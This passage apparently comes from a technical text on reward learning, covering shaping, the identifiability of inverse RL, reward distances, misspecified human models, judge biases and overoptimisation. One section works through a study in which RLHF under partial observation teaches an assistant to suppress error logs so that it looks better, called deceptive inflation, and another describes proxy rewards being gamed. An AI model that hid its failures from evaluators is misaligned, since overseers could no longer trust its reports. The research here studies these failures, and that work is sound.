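Potential shaping affects the speed of learning. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose table starts from the potential. The potential thus acts as a first guess at how promising each state is. If the guess is perfect, the learner only needs to look one step ahead. For the cyclist, the true best returns are Φ(Far) = 0.8 and Φ(Near) = 1, and with these potentials both correct moves have a shaped reward of 0, while turning back has −0.36.

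### From behaviour back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers to copy skilled performance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real aims if the goal is to copy their behaviour, though it must if the goal is to find out what they want.

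The shaping theorem limits what behaviour can reveal about a reward, because behaviour that stays the same under shaping cannot show whether the reward includes a shaping term. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a cruder problem in 2000. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward is consistent with anything a demonstrator might do. Ng and Russell used a linear program to pick the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but the designer chooses that criterion rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

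The maximum-entropy model removes the degeneracy by assuming that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The person maximises expected return plus 1/λ times the entropy of each choice, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Apart from a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective from the previous section with a uniform reference policy and β = 1/λ, applied at every step. The same derivation gives

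π(a | s) = exp(λ(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus γ times the average of V over the next state, and V(s) = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λQ(s, a)). If the reward is zero and every state offers the same number of actions, this model predicts uniformly random behaviour. Zero no longer explains a person who does something on purpose.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues had reached a similar model in 2008 by another route. Many distributions over trajectories match a demonstrator's average behaviour, and the group chose the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond that match. Under this distribution, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that this model agrees with the step-by-step model when the environment is deterministic but not when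 it involves chance. Suppose a person with λ = 1 can take a guaranteed reward of 3 or a gamble with an even chance of 4 or 0. The trajectory model gives the gamble a weight of (e⁴ + e⁰)/2 = 27.8 and the guaranteed reward a weight of e³ = 20.1, so it predicts that the person gambles 58% of the time. The step-by-step model compares the gamble's average reward of 2 with the guaranteed 3 and predicts 27%.

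### The ambiguity that remains

Solving the policy formula for the reward gives

r(s, a) = (1/λ) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next state).

The behaviour determines the first term but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state can take V's place. The resulting reward gives Q(s, a) = (1/λ) ln π(a | s) + v(s), and since the probabilities sum to 1, the formula for V gives back v. An environment with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n of the unknowns free. The free part is potential shaping with Φ = −v.

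For example, suppose a visitor moves between two rooms, X and Y, and can stay or switch at each step. With γ = 0.8 and λ = 1, the visitor chooses Y as the next room 73% of the time, whichever room they are in. A reward of 1 for each choice of Y predicts this behaviour. So does a reward of 1.25 for each step that begins in Y, which is discounted to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 when the visitor chooses. The two rewards differ by shaping with Φ(Y) = 1.25 and Φ(X) = 0.

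Cao and colleagues show that a second demonstrator, with the same reward but a different discount factor, can reveal whether the reward comes from choosing Y or from being in Y. A less patient visitor with γ = 0.25 still chooses Y 73% of the time if the choice itself earns the reward. If being in Y earns it, Y's advantage at the time of choosing falls to 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31, and the visitor chooses Y 58% of the time.

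The difference can affect behaviour. Suppose both visitors maximise their returns, and staying in X now earns 0.5 a step. The patient visitor goes to Y under either reward. The impatient one goes to Y only if the choice itself earns the reward, and otherwise stays in X. Someone who had watched only the patient visitor could not predict what the impatient one would do.

A second environment with different transitions can resolve ambiguity in the reward, as a second discount factor can. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when no potential in the first environment produces the same change in reward as a potential in the second, apart from trivial cases. In the two corridors from earlier, the robot's actions never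 affect where it goes next, so the discount factor doesn't influence its behaviour and a second one adds no information.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced it almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant in all six runs, apart from small numerical errors.

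The test used exact policies, but in practice an observer must estimate them. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too alike, small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. The observer must also know λ and both discount factors, and be sure that the two demonstrators want the same thing. Alternatively, the observer could assume that the reward depends only on the state, which in the example selects the reward for being in Y. That assumption would give the wrong answer if the visitor valued the choice.

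### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues carried out this analysis for many kinds of data. They also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which permits another hidden change. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns 1 in both cases. Changing the rewards to 3 and −1 leaves the average at 1. They call such a change S′-redistribution, a term that also covers any change to the rewards of impossible transitions.

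The table assumes unlimited data from one known environment. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known λ, applied to the returns of two clips or trajectories.

| Data | Changes in the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
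| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | As in the row above, plus multiplication by a positive number |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero; rewards of impossible transitions |
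| A maximum-entropy or Boltzmann-rational policy | Any shaping; S′-redistribution |
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

The sixth row covers a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses as in the maximum-entropy model but values each action as if all later choices would be optimal. Comparisons between chatbot responses to a prompt x determine the reward only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt. This constant is the one-step case of shaping, −Φ(x).

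The first row looks very good, but its result depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison. The result also depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rate the model assumes, because the size of each gap in reward between clips is inferred from the frequency of mistakes. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the clips, so they appear lower in the table.

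Ambiguity in a reward matters only if it affects what the reward is used for. By Skalse and colleagues' test, a data source is sufficient for a purpose if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. For finding an optimal policy in the same environment, every data source in the table is sufficient except error-free comparisons of clips. Those comparisons are insufficient because the order of rewards alone does not determine choices between uncertain outcomes.

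Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter requirement. Two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The information in the last row of the table is then not enough either, since knowing the best policies does not determine how the others compare.

Using the reward in a new environment is much harder. In the earlier example, an action leads to two states with equal probability and earns 1 in each. Rewards of −49 and 51 also average 1, so they produce the same policies. If the probabilities in the new environment are 60% and 40%, the action's expected reward becomes 0.6 × (−49) + 0.4 × 51 = −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, even slightly, S′-redistribution can give an action any expected reward in the new environment. No amount of behaviour from the first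 environment can prevent this. Comparisons of clips would rule it out in this example, because they show the two outcomes separately. The problem also does not arise if the reward cannot depend on the next state.

### Why ordinary distance misleads

A learned reward will rarely be exactly equivalent to the true one, so researchers also need to measure how far apart two rewards are. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is a poor measure because it depends on the scale of the rewards, even when scale doesn't affect how they rank policies. In the three-response example, the true rewards are (2, 1, 0). The rewards (20, 10, 0) rank all policies in the same order but are at a distance of 20.1 from the true rewards, while (0, 1, 2) ranks them in reverse order and is at a distance of only 2.8. We can even bring a reward and its opposite as close together as we like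 by multiplying both by a small enough positive number, which leaves their rankings unchanged.

A reward model that scores well on held-out data may still fail when a policy is trained on it, because the policy may produce behaviour unlike the test data. One can instead train a policy on the reward and measure its true return, but this takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could come from either the reward or the training.

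### Building a better distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", removes irrelevant differences between reward functions before measuring the rest. The calculation has three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Pick any fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and let V(s) now be its expected return from state s. Replace the reward for each state and action by the average of r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the next state. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so its effects cancel, and averaging removes S′-redistribution.
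2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, for instance its Euclidean length, unless it is zero. This removes the effect of scale.
3. Compare. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

In the two-room example, the first step turns both candidate rewards into 0.5 for choosing Y and −0.5 for choosing X, so the distance between them is zero. With a single prompt, the step subtracts the average reward. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C become (1, 0, −1), and dividing by √2 gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). A learned reward of (2, 0, 1), which swaps the values of B and C, becomes (0.71, −0.71, 0) after the same steps, and the distance between the two results is 1.

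| Learned reward for A, B, C | Euclidean distance from (2, 1, 0) | STARC distance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 75% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 100% |

The last column shows the largest possible fall in expected true reward from switching to a policy with equal or higher expected learned reward. The fall is given as a share of the difference in expected true reward between the best and worst policies. In the third row, the worst switch is from an even mixture of A and B to always answering C. Both policies have an expected learned reward of 1, but the expected true reward falls from 1.5 to 0, which is 75% of the range.

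Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance d controls this loss from both sides. For any environment with finitely many states and actions, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × d ≤ largest possible loss ≤ U × d.

The upper bound guarantees that a small distance means a small loss, and the lower bound ensures that when the distance is large, some switch between policies causes a large loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same way. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room to improve on STARC under this definition of loss.

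The definition is strict, however. It counts every possible switch between policies, including ones that no training run would make, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker criterion might allow a more permissive distance. (A later section asks when optimising an imperfect reward is safe.)

### The predecessor, and how well the distances work

STARC builds on EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. EPIC removes shaping by replacing r(s, a, s′) with

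r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). For the three-response example this is exactly half the STARC distance.

EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, which helps when they are unknown, but it therefore gives impossible transitions as much weight as real ones. Suppose two rewards share large, varied values on transitions that never happen and are opposites everywhere else. Their correlation can be close to 1, in which case EPIC assigns them a small distance even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. EPIC has a regret bound, but the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, which can be very large even when all achievable returns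 are similar. A later distance, DARD, takes the transitions into account but was introduced without a regret bound.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. They calculated regret only from optimal policies, so the test was narrower than the theorem.

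They also tested a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distances from the true reward put four alternatives in the expected order: 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for one with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. But the true distance to the shaped version is 0, and sampling noise can only add to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. With this much noise, the method can rank candidate rewards, but it cannot confirm that any of them is close enough to the true reward for the upper bound to be useful.

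## Learning from people who make mistakes

To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, an observer needs to know how the reward leads to the behaviour. The previous section took this link as given, but people forget things, misjudge odds and act against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the observer assumes nothing about the link, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

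### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose someone always picks A in the three-response example. A rational planner, which picks the response with the highest reward, explains this if the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. An anti-rational planner, which picks the response with the lowest reward, explains it equally well if the rewards are −2, −1 and 0. Every combination of planner and reward has an opposite like this, because reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged.

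Some pairs explain any behaviour whatsoever:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

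A planner that ignores the reward is compatible with every reward function, which proves the theorem. Watching the person longer does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

Acting on such poor information can lead to high regret. A policy's regret under R is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Under −R, the regret is the policy's return under R minus the worst possible return under R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R, so at least one is half that difference or more. In the example, always answering A has a regret of 0 if the rewards are (2, 1, 0) and 2 if they are (−2, −1, 0). Always answering B has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

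### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't work here to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so a program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines. A few more lines turn a program for the policy into a program for one of the degenerate pairs. If c is the length of each addition, then for every compatible pair (p, R),

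K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c.

The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The mirror image of the correct pair is almost exactly as simple as the correct pair, since it adds only two minus signs.

The correct pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is and account for details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue for this informally, because a precise definition of the correct pair would already solve the problem. The mirror-image problem does not depend on this part of the argument. Choosing the mirror image is also the most dangerous mistake, since a system that adopted it would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

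The constant c depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the shortest program, but the language's designer would have to know that pair in advance. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity sufficient to identify the correct pair either.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

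They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. These two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only by assuming they had correctly identified which part of her thinking was about the cards.

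The usual normative assumption in reward learning is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(λ × value of c), where λ is positive. When λ is near 0 the choice is almost random, and as λ grows the person picks the best option more reliably.

| λ | Probability of A (reward 2) | Probability of B (reward 1) | Probability of C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
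| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With two options and λ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Requiring λ to be positive rules out explaining the same choices as those of an anti-rational person with rewards −R, since that would need a negative λ.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose we know only the average amount by which a person's choices fall short of the best reward. The Boltzmann distribution assumes the least beyond this, meaning it has the highest entropy. In the three-response example, an average shortfall of 0.42 corresponds to λ = 1. However, the argument is about what to assume when we know nothing else about a person's mistakes, and psychologists know a good deal about them.

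### One likelihood for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues use the same assumption to interpret many kinds of behaviour as choices. For each kind, the designer specifies the options the person had and the robot trajectory that each option stands for, ψ(c). If r(ψ(c)) is the return of that trajectory, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | r) = exp(λ r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(λ r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum is over all the options c′.

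| Feedback | The person's options | The trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | For the button, the path so far and then standing still; for doing nothing, the planned path |

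For example, suppose a robot with muddy wheels is heading for a rug, and it isn't sure whether its owner minds mud on the rug. It considers two possible reward functions, which give these returns:

| Trajectory | If the owner minds | If the owner doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug to the goal | −1 | 2 |
| Go round the rug to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Stop before the rug | 0 | 0 |

The owner switches the robot off just before it reaches the rug. With λ = 1, an owner who minds would do this with probability σ(0 − (−1)) = 0.73, and one who doesn't, with probability σ(0 − 2) = 0.12. If the robot started with even odds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) = 86% that the owner minds.

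The owner then demonstrates the task by going round the rug. The options are now all three trajectories, and the probability of this choice is 0.67 if the owner minds and 0.24 if not. Multiplying the odds raises the robot's estimate to 94%. (A later section covers whether a robot has an incentive to let its owner switch it off.)

The strength of these conclusions depends on λ. If the robot assumed λ = 0.1, meaning that the owner presses buttons almost at random, the switch-off would raise the probability only from 50% to 54%.

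The robot's conclusion also depends on the list of options, which the designer can easily get wrong because nobody writes it down. Suppose the owner had instead demonstrated the task by crossing the rug, because they thought the way round was blocked. Starting from even odds, a robot that wrongly includes the way round as an option assigns an 88% probability that the owner doesn't mind. With the correct options, it would assign only 77%. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

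### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, classifies errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour. It considers an observer who has unlimited data but assumes a different behavioural model from the one the person follows. An error is harmless if the learned reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, to rank all policies the same way. The table gives the results for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality.

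| What the observer gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of λ | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most likely one in every state | Yes | No |
| The discount factor γ | No | No |
| The transition probabilities | No | No |

A wrong λ only changes the scale of the learned reward, which is harmless unless developers add a KL penalty. If λ is really 2 and the observer assumes 1, the learned rewards in the three-response example are (4, 2, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0). With a KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

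The second row covers a person whose λ varies from state to state. Suppose annotators are careful with questions about medicine (λ = 2) and careless with questions about poetry (λ = 1). An observer who assumes λ = 1 throughout still finds the best answer to every question, but overestimates by a factor of two how much good medical answers matter. A designer who uses the learned reward to choose between a policy that is better at medicine and one that is better at poetry may then choose the wrong one.

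An observer who assumes that people always act optimally has to conclude that even a single mistake was also a best action. The maximum-entropy model from the previous section tolerates a wrong λ, but by the stricter standard it tolerates no other error.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. The two rooms from the previous section show why. At each step, a visitor chooses X or Y as the next room, and the appeal of Y is the reward for choosing it plus γ times the reward for being there.

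Suppose the visitor dislikes choosing Y (a reward of −1) and has γ = 0.80 and λ = 1. They choose Y 27% of the time. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.82 can explain this with a reward of 81 for choosing Y and −100 for each step that starts at Y, because 81 − 0.82 × 100 = −1. But with the visitor's real discount factor, γ = 0.80, the same rewards give Y a value of 81 − 0.80 × 100 = +1, so a system that optimised them would always choose Y.

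The general reason is potential shaping, which is invisible only to an observer who uses the matching discount factor. With any other discount factor, part of the added reward doesn't cancel, and that part can be large because the potential has no upper limit. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the difference between the two discount factors, the learned reward can be about as far from the true one in STARC distance as (2, 0, 1) is from (2, 1, 0). This holds in every environment except those where actions don't affect what happens next.

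Errors about the transition probabilities have the same effect, because of S′-redistribution. The observer is in effect learning a reward in one environment and using it in another, and the previous section showed that this can go badly wrong even if the environments differ only slightly.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. A person who is almost indifferent between two options, with a reward gap of 0.01, chooses the better one 50.25% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.75% will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality, can rule out large STARC errors of this kind. This seems less worrying than the result on discounting, because a person who is almost indifferent loses little if the system gets their preference wrong.

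These are worst cases. An algorithm that favours small rewards would not return 81 and −100 when −1 explains the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them.

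Better models are available for some known biases. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, but psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens out, fits people's choices better. Researchers have adapted inverse reinforcement learning to people who discount this way and to people who are sensitive to risk. Others have tried to learn the behavioural model from data, but have found this considerably difficult in practice.

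### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Some mistakes come from missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an evaluator who is Boltzmann-rational but sees only part of what a system did. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares two trajectories by their expected returns under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good each trajectory looks instead of how good it is.

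In one example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. The return is 1 if the assistant stops after installing the driver, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A failed installation then leaves no trace in the log, and the return is −5 because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

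When the log shows only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If they consider both equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors has an apparent return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

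| After installing the driver | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors, although logging them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it by more. In this case, a more suspicious evaluator would prevent it, because hiding errors no longer gives the assistant an advantage once the suspicion exceeds 5/6.

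An evaluator's suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. In the second case, CUDA rarely installs successfully and the assistant should simply stop. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that it rates stopping very poorly, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which shows that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which the policy has a lower true return but the evaluator underestimates that return by less. A milder example is a student who spends a whole meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

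Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever partial observation leads RLHF to a policy that isn't truly optimal, provided that the truly optimal policy doesn't also look best and each state always produces the same observation. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. This means either the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

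### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the designer knew the evaluator's beliefs, the learning algorithm could treat each judgement as a judgement of what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases, which were versions of the installation problem and a similar one. Standard RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three.

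The remaining failure was due to ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the values of these two outcomes. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors can therefore fit the feedback perfectly, provided it undervalues success with normal logging enough to keep the average the same. Without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, unlike the errors in discounting above.

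People don't form a probability distribution over everything a computer might have done, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that they think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. The true return is the sum over features of each feature's strength times its value to the person. The person's feedback is the same sum, but calculated with the strengths they believe the features have.

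In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Suppose an evaluator rates such a video 3, believing that the hand grasped the ball, and rates another video 1, believing that the hand grasped the ball and also scratched it. From these ratings and beliefs, a grasp is worth 3 and a scratch −2. A trajectory in which the hand only hovers in front of the ball is therefore worth 0, even though the evaluator rated it 3.

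The method can also assign a value of −2 to a scratch without a grasp, even though the evaluator never believed they saw one, because subtracting one set of believed features from the other isolates the scratch. In general, the feedback determines every return if the true features of each possible trajectory are a weighted sum of believed features from the observations. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. If the evaluator never believes that the ball is scratched, the feedback does not determine the value of a scratch.

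Researchers don't have a list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré prove that a richer set of features is enough if a linear map translates it into a person's features in a way that matches that person's beliefs. They suggest taking the richer features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they don't test the idea.

### How real judges deviate

Inconsistent answers do not by themselves contradict Boltzmann rationality. A person who chooses A over B 73% of the time will give the same answer twice only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. *Video2World* (2026), which asked people to compare the work of coding agents, secretly repeated 12 comparisons and got the same answer in 8 of them. Boltzmann rationality predicts about that rate for a moderate preference, but 12 repeats are too few to be strong evidence.

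Systematic errors are a bigger problem than random ones, because more data doesn't average them out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing datasets of human ratings. The mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had only been adding random noise, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Removing any group of raters would change some close votes, but the researchers found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions.

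Some of these annotators may have had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues point to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. Checking for consistency would catch this, but it wouldn't catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else. (Genuine differences in what people want are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

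Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of people, but these judges have biases of their own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave AI judges the same pairs of responses in both orders. In English, their verdicts stayed the same only 60% of the time. In 18.9% of comparisons they picked whichever response was shown first both times, and in 2.2% they picked whichever was shown second both times. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so these figures may not hold for the best models of 2026.

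Ignoring a judge's preference for the first response shown can badly distort a Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose a judge chooses the first response with probability σ(gap + 4), where the gap is the first response's reward minus the second's, and one response is better by 1. The judge picks the better response with probability σ(5) = 0.993 when it comes first and σ(−3) = 0.047 when it comes second. The average is 0.52, so fitting a model without a position term gives a gap of only 0.08. *OSCAR* (2026) found the same drop in a judge's fitted sensitivity to quality, from 1 to 0.08, and adding a position term restored it to 1. *DIAL* (2026) also corrects several AI judges for display order, then combines them with a limited number of human comparisons.

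Random ordering keeps a position bias from favouring any particular response. It doesn't remove a bias towards length, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position, so a reward model fitted to these verdicts will give higher scores to longer responses. A designer can add length to the model as a separate term and leave it out of the reward, but must first decide that the judges' preference for length is a mistake and not part of what people want. The designer cannot decide this from the verdicts, because the two possibilities correspond to planner–reward pairs that explain the verdicts equally well.

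## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

A reward model that overvalues length does little harm while it only scores existing answers. Once a policy trains on it, the answers grow and soon become longer than any in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the learned proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

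### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive because every stage of training needs many new judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to score pairs of responses and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, set a tenth aside for testing, and fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's responses.

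They optimised either by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold reward. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold reward. Single prompts are erratic, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts. At 30,000 samples, for example, the top answer was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

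### How far best-of-n moves a policy

To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no single response is at all likely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n sampling changes a response's probability only through its rank, so the divergence between the policies is the divergence between these two densities:

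KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

Under the density n uⁿ⁻¹, the average of ln u is −1/n, and therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The divergence grows slowly with n, to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

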